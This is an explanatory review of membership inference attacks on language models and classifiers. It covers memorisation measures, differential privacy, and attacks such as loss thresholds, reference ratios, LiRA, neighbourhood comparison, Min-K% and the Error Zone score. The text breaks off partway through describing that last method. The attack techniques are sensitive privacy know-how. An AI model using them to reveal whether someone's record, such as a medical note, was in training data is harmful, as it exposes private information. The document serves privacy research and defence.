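# Membership inference on language models trained on short texts

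## What are membership inference and memorisation?

Membership inference is the task of working out, from a trained machine-learning model, whether a particular record was in its training data. Records in the training data are members, and all others are non-members. A procedure for telling them apart is called an attack, even when the model's own developers run it to check for leaks. The idea comes from genetics. In *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008) detected one person's DNA in a mixture of many people's, even when that person had contributed less than 0.1% of it. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) applied the idea to machine learning, attacking models that they had trained through Google's and Amazon's commercial services.

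Researchers have since studied the same question in language models. A common claim is that short texts, such as single sentences, one-line reviews and anything else up to about 30 tokens, are especially exposed. The results are mixed, and the studies differ in the kind of model, the dataset and the measure of success.

### Tokens, loss and training

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google model with a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. At each step, a model uses the tokens so far to assign every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities assigned to its tokens. For example, if the four tokens of a phrase get probabilities of 0.5, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, the phrase has a probability of 0.072.

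Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, so the four tokens above have losses of 0.69, 0.11, 1.61 and 0.22, an average of 0.66. The loss is near zero when that probability is high and grows as it falls. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, to lower the loss on the training data. Most attacks rely on this, because a text used in training tends to end up with a lower loss than it would otherwise have had.

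A classifier takes in a whole text and returns one probability per label. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the correct label. If a grammar classifier gives "acceptable" a probability of 0.97 for an acceptable sentence, the loss is 0.03. A classifier has only this one loss per text, while a model that predicts text has a loss for every token. An attacker therefore gets roughly ten numbers from a ten-token sentence and 300 from a 300-token review if the target predicts text, but one number from either if the target is a classifier. Because of this difference, findings about text length in one kind of model may not hold in the other.

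Training usually has two phases. Pretraining uses a very large general corpus (13 trillion tokens in the data mixture for VaultGemma), and fine-tuning then adapts the model to a task with a much smaller dataset, sometimes only a few thousand examples. *SoK* (Amit, Goldsteen and Farkash, 2024), a review of defences for fine-tuned models, considers fine-tuning data the more likely target, because pretraining data are largely public while fine-tuning data are typically proprietary.

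Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the model. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the pretrained weights and trains only small low-rank matrices added to each layer. A low-rank matrix can be written as the product of two thin matrices, so it has few numbers to learn. *LoRA* (2021) reports that the method reduces the number of trainable parameters for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 by a factor of up to 10,000.

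Four public datasets come up again and again in work on short texts:

- CoLA, the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, holds English sentences labelled acceptable or unacceptable.
- SST-2, from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, holds sentences and phrases from film reviews, labelled positive or negative.
- Rotten Tomatoes holds about 10,000 film-review snippets, mostly a sentence long, with the same two labels.
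- IMDb holds whole film reviews from the Internet Movie Database, again labelled positive or negative.

"Review data" can mean texts of one sentence or several hundred words, so we need to know which dataset a result came from before we can treat it as evidence about short texts.

### The membership game

The question becomes exact when it takes the form of a game:

1. A referee picks a record and tosses a coin. On heads the record goes into the training set, and on tails it stays out.
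2. The referee trains the model.
3. The attacker receives the record and access to the model, but does not learn how the coin fell.
4. The attacker guesses heads or tails.

An attacker with no information is right half the time. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) uses a variant in which the coin is flipped after training and decides whether the attacker gets a random member or a fresh record from the same source. In both versions, members and non-members differ only by chance. Otherwise, an attacker could score well without learning anything from the model, for example by noticing that the members are older or about different subjects.

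Attackers also differ in how much access they have to the model. In the black-box setting (the term used in *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*, Wu and Cao, 2025), the attacker can only send queries and read the outputs. In the white-box setting, the attacker can also see the weights.

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) applies the membership inference game to a real training recipe. The researchers assembled 7,814 pairs of documents, matched for source, length and difficulty. A coin flip decided which document in each pair would be added to a late stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI with about a billion parameters. The institute had already released a run of that stage without the added documents, so the new model could be compared with a nearly identical one.

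Such an experiment needs a measure of success. An attack normally gives each text a score, and a threshold turns that score into a guess about whether the text is a member. The table shows ten invented scores, five for members and five for non-members. In each row, the last two columns give the result of flagging that text and every text above it as members.

| Text | Score | Status | Members caught | Non-members wrongly flagged |
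|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | non-member | 0% | 20% |
| B | 0.93 | member | 20% | 20% |
| C | 0.90 | member | 40% | 20% |
| D | 0.84 | member | 60% | 20% |
| E | 0.77 | member | 80% | 20% |
| F | 0.61 | non-member | 80% | 40% |
| G | 0.52 | member | 100% | 40% |
| H | 0.40 | non-member | 100% | 60% |
| I | 0.33 | non-member | 100% | 80% |
| J | 0.15 | non-member | 100% | 100% |

AUC is the area under the curve that plots the fourth column against the fifth. It equals the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Here, the member scores higher in 19 of the 25 possible pairs of a member and a non-member, so the AUC is 0.76. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1.0.

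The true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate is the share of members an attack catches when its threshold is set to wrongly flag no more than a chosen share of non-members. If we accept one false positive in every five non-members, this attack catches four members out of five. To avoid false positives entirely, we have to set the threshold above text A, and the attack then catches no members. Studies often fix the false positive rate at 1%, which takes at least a hundred non-members to measure and many more to measure reliably.

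Carlini and colleagues argue that privacy should be judged by the second measure. An attack that identified one person in a thousand with certainty and guessed about everyone else would have an AUC barely above 0.5, but it would still be a serious breach for the people it identified. An attack can also beat chance on average and fail on the cases where it should be surest. When they attacked an image classifier by flagging images with low loss as members, the guesses were right 60% of the time on an even mix of members and non-members, but only 48% of the time among the 1% of images with the lowest loss.

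The OLMo experiment gave a similar result. For documents that entered training once, Banaei and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.767, but the attack caught only 3.8% of members at a 1% false positive rate. Both figures relied on a comparison with the near-twin, which no real attacker would have. If only 0.2% of the suspected documents were members, more than 99% of those flagged at that false positive rate would be false alarms.

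### Three things called memorisation

One line of research uses "memorise" in its everyday sense of being able to recite a text. Researchers usually test this by giving the model the first 50 tokens of a training text and checking whether the next 50 it generates match the original. They call a successful recovery "extraction".

A model's ability to reproduce a text is weaker evidence of memorisation than it seems. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, point out that a model that has learned to add can correctly answer a sum it never saw in training. The problem is acute for short passages. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, prompted the largest OLMo 2 model with Wikipedia text and checked whether it reproduced the next ten tokens. It did so for passages outside its training data about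 24% as often as for passages inside it. Ten tokens of ordinary prose are often predictable. They therefore recommend running the same test on comparable texts outside the training data, and calling a text memorised only if its probability is higher than those texts reach.

Another meaning drops recitation and asks what difference the text made. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the memorisation of a text x as

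mem(x) = (average performance on x of models trained with x) − (average performance on x of models trained without x)

They estimated it by training 400 models per dataset, each on a random quarter of the documents, and measuring the share of tokens that each model predicted correctly. A news item in capital letters scored 0.65, so models trained with it got 65 percentage points more of its tokens right than models trained without it. A stock-options notice built from a template scored only 0.04, because models could predict most of it from the many similar notices, and training on the notice itself made little difference. For a single trained model, the trace of a text is the corresponding difference between how the model treats the text after training on it and how it would have treated the text otherwise.

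The membership signal is the part of the trace that an attacker can detect. The attacker has only one model and cannot retrain it without the document to compare, so a trace can exist and go undetected. In the OLMo experiment, one exposure made each token of a document about 2% more probable on average, and in 85.4% of pairs the inserted document gained more than its partner. The effect was clear across thousands of pairs, but documents also varied for other reasons, and for most single documents that variation was large enough to hide the effect.

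A model can reveal that a text was in its training data even when it cannot practically be made to reproduce that text. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained a 140-million-parameter model once over about 7 million web texts. They attacked it using 128 comparison models, each trained on a random half of a larger pool. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest attack scores, 713 were members, compared with the 500 expected from guessing. When they tried to extract those members, even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of producing it once. A classifier that outputs only "acceptable" or "unacceptable" cannot reproduce any text, but training on a sentence can still change the probability it gives that sentence's label. A failed extraction is therefore no evidence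 that a text was absent from training, as Cooper and colleagues also stress.

### What membership alone gives away

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on notes about patients with one illness, such as HIV, and lets outsiders query it. An employer has a single line about a job applicant, which records a missed appointment but no diagnosis. If an attack shows that the line was in the fine-tuning data, the employer learns the diagnosis without the model having to output anything about the applicant. Shokri and colleagues give such a disease model as their example of a direct breach, and the US standards agency NIST (2025) cites studies of rare diseases. Membership is harmful here because all the patients in the data share a diagnosis, whereas membership in a general web crawl would tell the employer very little.

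One objection to treating membership inference as a privacy risk is that the attacker must already hold the record, and geneticists have debated this point. *Public Access to Genome-Wide Data* (Church, Heeney and colleagues, 2009) recounts that, after the work on DNA mixtures, the US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust closed public access even to aggregate genetic data from studies they had funded. The NIH reopened most summary results in 2019, except those from sensitive studies. *Haplotype-based membership inference from summary genomic data* sets out the reasoning that a target's genome is hard to obtain, and that whoever has it has arguably breached the person's privacy already. This reasoning is weaker for short texts, because anyone who received a one-line message already has a copy, and formulaic wording may be guessable.

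Differential privacy is a guarantee against this kind of leak, whatever method the attacker uses. Take two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and a training procedure M that involves some randomness. M is differentially private with parameters ε (epsilon) and δ (delta) if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

This means that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a small failure term δ. This also limits membership inference. Let S be the set of trained models that would lead the attacker to say "member". The left-hand probability is then the true positive rate, and the right-hand one is the false positive rate. With ε = 2 the factor is about 7.4, so at a 1% false positive rate no attack can identify more than about 7.4% of members. The guarantee weakens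 quickly as ε grows. NIST notes that the 2020 US census release used ε = 19.61, which makes the factor about 330 million, so the inequality places no limit on the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate. Actual leakage may be far below the bound.

Sinha and colleagues pretrained VaultGemma with a strict privacy guarantee, with ε of at most 2 and δ of about one in ten billion. They detected no memorisation in the 50-token recitation test, but found the model about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. The guarantee applies to sequences of 1,024 tokens, not to documents or people. A short text that sits inside one sequence gets the full protection, but a text that appears in several sequences gets weaker protection because each sequence counts as a separate record.

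## How does fine-tuning leave a trace of a single example?

During fine-tuning, each example changes the model's weights in a direction that lowers the loss on that example. The further the model's prediction was from the right answer, the larger the change.

### The push towards the correct answer

A model first computes a number called a score, or logit, for every possible token or label. The softmax function then turns the scores z into probabilities:

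p_v = e^(z_v) / Σ_u e^(z_u)

If y is the correct answer, the loss is −log p_y, which works out as

loss = −z_y + log Σ_u e^(z_u)

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss lists how quickly the loss changes as each score changes. The entry for the correct answer y is p_y − 1, and the entry for any other answer v is p_v, where p_y and p_v are the probabilities the model assigns to those answers. Each training step goes against the gradient, so it raises the correct answer's score in proportion to 1 − p_y and lowers the score of each other answer v in proportion to p_v.

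The four tokens in the earlier example had probabilities of 0.5, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, so the pushes towards them are 0.5, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2. The push towards the most surprising token is eight times the push towards the least surprising one. Labels work the same way, so if a classifier already gives the correct label a probability of 0.97, the push towards it is only 0.03.

This derivation does not depend on how the model computes its scores. *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports that a membership detector trained on transformers, the usual design for language models, also worked on state-space and recurrent models without retraining. The paper attributes this to cross-entropy training, which all these models shared. The result fits that explanation but does not rule out other things the models had in common.

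A large update from one example does not always leave a lasting trace, because all the examples share the same weights. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, split the effect of an update on a text's loss into three factors: the size of the update, the sensitivity of the text's loss to changes in the weights, and the alignment between the update and the direction that would lower that loss. They simulated updates at saved checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models, using 32 sequences from each of four groups. In the one-billion-parameter model, the sequences that the model could recite after seeing many copies had the smallest updates on average, but they stood out for the alignment between their own updates and their own loss, which was 0.3 to 0.4, against about 0.18 for sequences the model could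 not recite. Updates from other data tended to undo what the model had learned about these heavily repeated sequences, but had little effect on memorised sequences with five copies or fewer. These results come from pretraining. Fine-tuning is much shorter, which probably leaves less time for other data to overwrite a trace.

### Loss with the example and without it

Measured in loss, the trace of an example is

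trace = (loss on the example after training without it) − (loss on the example after training with it)

Everything else about the training stays the same. Because training involves randomness, each loss is ideally an average over several runs.

Suppose a grammar classifier's training data include the odd sentence "The soup tasted that it was salty", labelled "unacceptable", and the ordinary sentence "The soup was too salty", labelled "acceptable". The probabilities below are invented.

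| Sentence | Probability of correct label without it | Probability with it | Loss without it | Loss with it | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The soup tasted that it was salty | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| The soup was too salty | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The final losses are almost the same, but the odd sentence has a trace more than 20 times as large. The classifier would have got the ordinary sentence right even without training on it. A loss cannot fall below zero, so an example's trace cannot exceed its loss under a model trained without it. The ordinary sentence therefore could not have left a trace above 0.03, however long the training ran. The odd sentence could leave a large trace, but it would have left none if training had stopped before the model fitted it.

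Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defines the memorisation of a label as how much more likely the model is to predict it correctly after training with the example than without it. This measure is based on correct answers rather than loss, so the two can disagree. If every model trained without the odd sentence gave "unacceptable" a probability of 0.60, the prediction would be correct with or without that sentence in the training data, and Feldman's measure would be zero despite the large change in confidence.

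Under Feldman's definition, label memorisation averaged over examples and possible datasets equals the expected train-test gap, which is how much more accurate a model is on its training data than on unseen data of the same kind. A classifier that gets 98% of its training sentences right and 85% of new ones therefore has an average memorisation of about 0.13. A small gap is less informative about individual examples, because an average of 0.01 could mean that the model fully memorised one label in a hundred.

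Measuring these quantities directly would mean retraining the model without each example in turn. Feldman and Zhang estimate that this would take millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000 examples. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), they instead compared thousands of image classifiers, each trained on a random 70% of the data.

### Which examples leave large traces?

An example can leave a large trace only if the model would not have learned the answer from the rest of the training data. The wording may be rare, or the label may be wrong or unusual for that kind of text. Feldman and Zhang inspected the images with high memorisation scores and found a mixture of atypical and mislabelled cases.

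Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, found a similar pattern in short film reviews. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small pretrained model, on 6,920 sentences from SST-2. To avoid retraining, they scored each sentence by estimating how much the probability of its label would change if the sentence counted slightly less in training. The highest-scoring 10% of negative reviews averaged 35.8% positive phrases, compared with 14.9% for the lowest-scoring 10%. One of the most memorised positive reviews calls a film fascinating because "there is no clear-cut hero and no all-out villain". The two-word negative review "A mess" scored zero, so a short text does not necessarily leave a trace in a classifier.

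They also divided each score among the words of the sentence. The largest contributions tended to come from words that pointed to the wrong label, such as "tremendous promise" in a negative review. The model could learn from other reviews that this phrase is usually praise, but it had to learn the exception from the review itself.

Structurally complex passages are harder for models to recite, but they may still leave larger traces. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (Arnold, 2025) tested whether GPT-Neo models could recite passages from their pretraining data. Among passages with fewer than ten copies in the data, the models recited complex ones, such as a description of wildlife and boats around a lake, less often than simple ones, such as a website's privacy policy. But as in the Wikipedia test described earlier, a model may recite predictable text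 without having memorised it. Arnold's experiment did not include models trained without the passages, so it can't show how much of the recitation was due to memorisation.

### Why accuracy can require memorisation

Feldman argues that fitting odd cases and wrong labels can be necessary for good accuracy when a dataset has a long tail, meaning that rare kinds of example together make up a substantial share of it.

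In this argument, each class is a mixture of subpopulations. Negative film reviews might include plain insults, sarcastic praise and reviews that admire the acting but dismiss the film. In a dataset of n examples, some subpopulations will appear exactly once. If such a subpopulation makes up about 1/n of all data, more examples from it are likely to appear later, and memorising the label of its one example will help with those. If the subpopulation is far rarer, memorising the label is practically useless. One example is not enough to distinguish the two cases, so a learning algorithm has to memorise the useless examples to be sure of keeping the useful ones.

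In the simplest version of the model, where all labels are correct, Feldman proves that

expected error ≥ best achievable error + τ × (expected number of one-off examples the model gets wrong)

Here τ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation, given that it appeared exactly once in the training data. Feldman works out a case with 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations, where the second most common subpopulation is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones from their subpopulation, and τ is about 0.47/n. With ten equally common classes, the best achievable error is about 15%, and a learner that fails to fit these single examples has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

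The argument depends on several assumptions:

- The frequencies have a long tail, and the learner does not know them in advance.
- The learner cannot work out the label of a one-off example from the rest of the data.
- Learning one example changes the predictions for others in the same subpopulation, a condition Feldman calls coupling.
- Where labels may be wrong, the label the learner sees is still the most likely one. If a mislabelled sentence has many correctly labelled neighbours, memorising its label does not help and can do harm.

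Pretraining probably weakens the second assumption. A pretrained model has already learned much about English, so it may need only a few labelled examples to classify an unusual sentence correctly. The theory is also about labels, and does not explain why a classifier would need to memorise the wording of a review.

Experiments moderately support the theory. Feldman and Zhang found that about 32% of the training images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, had memorisation scores of at least 0.3. Removing them reduced test accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random. In Zheng and Jiang's SST-2 experiment, removing the most memorised 30% of sentences reduced accuracy by 1.44 points, compared with 0.70 for a random 30%. Both differences are under one point, and hard examples might be useful for reasons other than memorisation.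 Feldman and Zhang also found more specific evidence. Accuracy on 1,462 ImageNet test images depended strongly on particular memorised training images. For 1,298 of them, it depended strongly on only one such training image, as the theory would predict for rare subpopulations.

### Label loss and text loss

A classifier's loss covers only the label, so training doesn't directly reward the classifier for predicting the words of the text. It can most directly memorise the pairing of the text with its label. Training a model to predict the text pushes it to predict every name and number, including those irrelevant to the task.

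Elmahdy, Inan and Sim (2022), in *Privacy Leakage in Text Classification*, tested whether an attacker could recover words from a classifier's training data. They fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained model, to assign 10,000 Reddit posts to 100 forums. They added 100 copies of a sequence of ten random words to the training data, labelled with the rarest forum. The attack took the start of the sequence, tried every possible next word and ranked the words by the probability the classifier then gave to that forum. At first this hardly worked, because the classifier was already confident after seven to nine words, and the missing words barely changed the result. The researchers then added sequences with the same opening but different endings and labels, so that the label depended on the ending. After this change, the attack ranked the missing last word among its top 100 candidates in nine runs out of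 ten. It did the same for the last two words in three runs, and for the last three in none. With ten copies instead of 100, it found the last word in only one run. *Deconstructing Classifiers* (2023) describes a later attack of this type and also gives the number of missing words as the attack's main limitation.

In classifiers trained on CoLA or film reviews, unusual wording therefore leaves a trace mainly when it makes the label hard to predict. A review that contains a stranger's full name and the word "awful" may leave almost no trace in a sentiment classifier, because "awful" is enough to predict the label. Training a model to predict the text of the same review would strongly increase the probability it assigns to the name. Grammar examples may expose somewhat more of their wording, since linguists often present them in near-identical pairs with different labels, such as "She put the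 book on the table" and "She put the book". The classifier has to use the words that differ to tell them apart, much as the added sequences forced BERT to do.

Models fine-tuned for the same task can be trained with different losses. For example, a developer can fine-tune a text-predicting model to write "acceptable" or "unacceptable" after each sentence. If the training code computes the loss on every token, the model can memorise the sentence as well as the label. If the code computes the loss only on the label, the model has the same training target as a classifier.

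### Where the trace sits in a text

When a model does train on every token, the trace is uneven. In *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on 10,000 educational texts for three passes (epochs) through the data. Fine-tuning lowered the average loss per token by 0.393 on these texts and by 0.331 on unseen texts from the same source. About 84% of the improvement on a training text would therefore have happened without training on that text, leaving an average trace of only about 0.06 per token.

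The tokens that improved most were mainly words typical of the subject, and they improved about as much in non-members. Training may raise the probability of such words strongly at first, but many texts contain them, so no single text makes much difference. Members and non-members differed most clearly at tokens that the fine-tuned model predicted worse than the original did, where predictions tended to worsen less for members. Chen and colleagues suggest that raising the probability of common subject words lowers the probability of others, and that training on a text partly offsets this drop for the words in that text.

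Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, tested the gradient argument by separating the tokens a fine-tuned model guessed wrongly from those it guessed correctly. In a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, fine-tuning moved the correct token up the ranking at 69% of the wrongly guessed positions in members and 52% in non-members. At the correctly guessed positions, the figures were 32% and 28%. The Error Zone score, an attack described in the next section, uses this difference. Part of the difference comes from the measure itself, because a token that the original model already ranked first cannot move higher.

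Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, give the example of a training sentence containing Alice's phone number. Any competent model can predict "is" after "Alice's phone number", so a model trained on the sentence differs little from a reference model on that token, but it differs a lot on the digits. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the 10% of positions with the largest gains over the reference accounted for between 30% and 89% of the total gain. Some of that gain reflects ordinary learning about the subject, so these figures do not directly measure how concentrated the trace is. But in a separate test with artificial records that they added to the training data or left out, the same comparison identified the tokens that had gained most from inclusion with an AUC of 0.99.

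Tao and Shokri (2025), in *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA*, turn this kind of comparison into a membership score for each token. A text of k tokens gives k − 1 predictions. For each one, the method compares the actual token x with every alternative z in the vocabulary:

score = Σ_z p_ref(z) × log [ (p(x) / p_ref(x)) / (p(z) / p_ref(z)) ]

In this formula, p is the probability from the model under attack, and p_ref is the average probability from the reference models. Suppose the actual token x has a probability of 0.1 in the reference models and 0.6 in the target model, and the alternatives all shrink in proportion, from a total of 0.9 to 0.4. The actual token is then six times as probable as before and each alternative is 4/9 as probable, a ratio of 13.5. The logarithm of 13.5 is 2.60, and multiplying it by 0.9, the alternatives' total probability in the reference models, gives a score of 2.34.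 The score is zero if the target and reference models assign the same probabilities.

In GPT-2 models fine-tuned on AG News, a collection of news articles, people's names had an average score of 0.156, compared with 0.095 for words that were not names, dates or quantities. In ai4privacy, a dataset of texts with synthetic private information, private tokens scored slightly lower than other tokens, averaging 0.076 compared with 0.090. A passage's average score was a poor guide to private leakage. One passage averaged only 0.207 even though its private tokens averaged 0.667, and two of the ten highest-scoring passages contained no private tokens.

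## How do attacks read that trace?

An attacker can measure only one of the two losses that make up a trace, the loss after training, and has to estimate the other. The main attacks differ mostly in how they estimate it.

### The loss threshold

In the simplest attack, the attacker queries the model with the text, computes the loss on its label or the average loss over its tokens, and flags the text as a member if the loss is below a threshold. This takes one query and requires only the probability of the correct label or tokens.

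A low loss can mean that the model trained on a sentence or just that the sentence is easy. The grammar classifier in the earlier example trained on the odd sentence "The soup tasted that it was salty" and gives its correct label a probability of 0.98. If the classifier did not train on the easy sentence "The soup was hot" but gives its correct label a probability of 0.99, the losses are 0.020 for the odd sentence and 0.010 for the easy one (all the numbers in this example are invented). Any loss threshold that flags the odd sentence as a member would then also flag the easy one, which is a non-member.

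When Carlini and colleagues ran this attack on their image classifier, it identified no members at a 0.1% false positive rate. But the 1% of images with the highest losses were all non-members, as the attack predicted. A high loss is therefore good evidence that a record was not in the training data, but a low loss does little to show that it was.

The zlib correction, named after a compression program, takes little compute. It adjusts the score for how far the program can shrink the text, because repetitive text compresses well and is easy to predict. In nine tests by Ilić and colleagues on fine-tuned models, the correction changed the AUC by no more than 0.01.

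### The reference ratio

A better correction is to ask a second model how easy the text is. The score is

score(x) = log [p_target(x) / p_ref(x)] = (loss under the reference model) − (loss under the target model)

For longer texts, attackers usually average this over the tokens. The ideal reference is the same model trained without x. Attackers targeting a fine-tuned model usually use the pretrained model that the developer started from instead, and this adds only one query per text.

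Suppose a reference classifier that was trained on neither soup sentence gives the correct label a probability of 0.989 for the easy sentence and, as before, 0.60 for the odd one. The scores are then 0.001 and 0.49, so the easy non-member no longer looks like a member.

This attack typically errs by attributing to a text what the model learned from related texts. In the OLMo experiment, Banaei and colleagues inserted many arXiv papers into the training data. The log-probability of arXiv papers they had not inserted also rose, by 0.042 per token. Inserted papers gained only 0.023 more than their held-out partners. A single threshold for all sources therefore works badly. Setting a separate threshold for each source raised the share of members caught from 3.8% to 16.5% at a 1% false positive rate.

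The attack's success also depends on how close the reference is to the ideal one. In tests by Banaei and colleagues, a reference trained on the same data as their near-twin, but in a different order, kept 92% of the twin's advantage over guessing. Attacks without a reference had AUCs within 0.07 of 0.5, the score for guessing. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark of membership attacks, describes a common substitute, a smaller model from the same family, which is expected to memorise less of the training data the two models share. When Chen and colleagues attacked their fine-tuned Pythia model, the AUC was 0.703 with the model's own pretrained version as the reference and 0.656 with a much smaller, 160-million-parameter Pythia.

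### LiRA

The Likelihood Ratio Attack, or LiRA, estimates how the model would treat a text both with and without training on it. Carlini and colleagues designed it as follows:

1. Draw many datasets of the same kind as the target's training data, and train a model on each. Half of these models train on the text x and half do not.
2. Record the probability p that each model gives to the correct label of x, and convert it to log-odds, φ(p) = log [p / (1 − p)]. Carlini and colleagues found that log-odds roughly follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, whereas losses do not.
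3. Fit one normal curve to the log-odds from models trained with x, and another to those from models trained without it.
4. Query the target model and compute its log-odds φ for x. The score is

Λ = (height of the "with" curve at φ) / (height of the "without" curve at φ)

For "The soup was hot", the target's log-odds are 4.60. If the "with" curve is centred at 4.8 and the "without" curve at 4.5, both with a standard deviation of 0.5, Λ is 0.94, which is very slight evidence against membership. For the odd sentence, the log-odds are 3.89. If the curves are centred at 3.9 and 0.4, both with a standard deviation of 1, Λ is about 440. LiRA clearly separates the member from the easy non-member, even though the non-member had the lower loss.

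Unlike the reference ratio, LiRA accounts for how much a text's score varies between training runs. A rise of 0.5 in log-odds would be strong evidence of membership for a text whose score hardly varies, but weak evidence for one whose score often moves by 2. LiRA typically errs by missing members. For example, the two curves for "The soup was hot" overlap so much that the attack could not confidently identify the sentence as a member even if it were one.

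The main drawback is the amount of computation required. Carlini and colleagues trained 256 comparison models for most of their experiments, though the same models can serve for every text in a dataset. The attacker also needs similar data and must know the training method well enough to imitate it. In an "offline" version that takes less computation, the attacker trains only models without x, before knowing which texts to test, and then measures how unusual the target's score would be for a non-member. At a 0.1% false positive rate, this version's true positive rate was at most 20% lower than the full attack's.

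Carlini and colleagues also tested LiRA on single sentences. They split WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, into a million sentences and trained a small GPT-2 model on half of them for 20 epochs. On an even mix of members and non-members, the loss threshold was right 50.0% of the time, no better than guessing, and LiRA was right 65.6% of the time. At a 0.1% false positive rate, LiRA caught only 1.4% of the members, even though the model had trained on each of them 20 times. An older attack, which subtracts the average loss of models trained without the sentence, caught 1.1%. On the image classifier, LiRA caught 8.4% and the older attack caught 1.3%. So for these sentences, most of the improvement over the loss threshold came from correcting for difficulty, and LiRA's fitted curves added little.

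### The neighbourhood attack

Mattern, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison*, sought to avoid the high false positive rate of a simple threshold. Their attack uses altered copies of the text in place of a reference model. A second model, trained to fill in blanks, replaces words to create n neighbours of the text x. For "The soup was hot", these might include "The soup was warm" and "The stew was hot". The score is

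score(x) = log p(x) − average of log p(neighbour) over the n neighbours

A high score means the model gives this exact wording a higher probability than similar ones. The attack needs token probabilities from the target model. Ilić and colleagues estimate that it also needs about 101 forward passes (runs of a model on one text) for each text it tests.

The comparison is fair only if the neighbours are as natural as the original, and replacing words often makes a text less natural. Almost any competent model would give a proverb a higher probability than its altered versions, whether or not the fine-tuning data included it. This problem is probably worse for short sentences, because each replaced word is a larger part of the text.

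Fu, Wang and colleagues, in *Practical Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Large Language Models via Self-prompt Calibration*, found that the neighbourhood attack worked poorly when training had stopped before the model overfitted. Their attack, SPV-MIA, uses both paraphrases of the text and a reference model. It prompts the target model with short texts, then fine-tunes the reference model on the target's output, which should resemble the private training data. It measures how much the text stands out from its paraphrases in the target model, and subtracts the same measurement in the reference model. The attack needs about 42 forward passes per text, plus the training of the reference model. SPV-MIA was the strongest of the earlier attacks that Ilić and colleagues tested in 2026.

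### Min-K%

Min-K% averages the log-probabilities of the least probable k% of a text's tokens and flags the text if this average is high. It needs no reference or altered copies. The reasoning is that an unseen text is likely to contain a few tokens to which the model gives very low probability, while training should have raised the probability of such tokens in a member. For the four-token phrase in the earlier examples, with k at 25, the score is the log-probability of the single least probable token, −1.61. With k at 20, the score of a ten-token sentence depends on only two tokens.

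A variant called Min-K%++ first compares each token's log-probability with the mean and spread of log-probabilities across the vocabulary at that position. Both versions take one forward pass, but Min-K%++ needs probabilities for the whole vocabulary. In *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Lu, Chi and colleagues (2025) note a known weakness of this approach, that non-members made up of common words can look like training data. Min-K%++ had a lower AUC than the plain loss threshold in all nine tests by Ilić and colleagues.

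The older attacks perform similarly on short passages. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) compares them on 32-token texts and four large pretrained models. The average AUC was 0.650 for the loss threshold, 0.635 for the reference ratio, 0.667 for the neighbourhood attack and 0.672 for Min-K%. The paper's own attack, which estimates word probabilities instead of reading them from the model, reached 0.848, so hiding token probabilities may not be enough to prevent an attack. But these figures are hard to reconcile with the OLMo experiment, where members were chosen by coin flip and attacks without a reference barely beat chance. Differences in content between members and non-members may explain part of the higher scores.

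Lu and colleagues propose another attack that needs no reference model. They place similar texts, or altered copies of the text itself, in the prompt and measure how much this raises the text's probability. A member should gain little, because fine-tuning has already produced most of the possible improvement. On HealthcareMagic, a dataset of medical conversations, this attack had an AUC of 0.942, compared with 0.837 for Min-K%. In principle, it could misclassify a non-member that the model already predicts well, because that text would also gain little.

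### The Error Zone score

The Error Zone attack, EZ-MIA, uses the pretrained model as its reference but looks only at tokens that the fine-tuned model predicts wrongly. As the gradient formula implies, these are the positions where training on a text pushes hardest. For a text x₁, …, x_T, Ilić and colleagues define the shift at position t as

δ_t = log p_target(x_t | earlier tokens) − log p_ref(x_t | earlier tokens)

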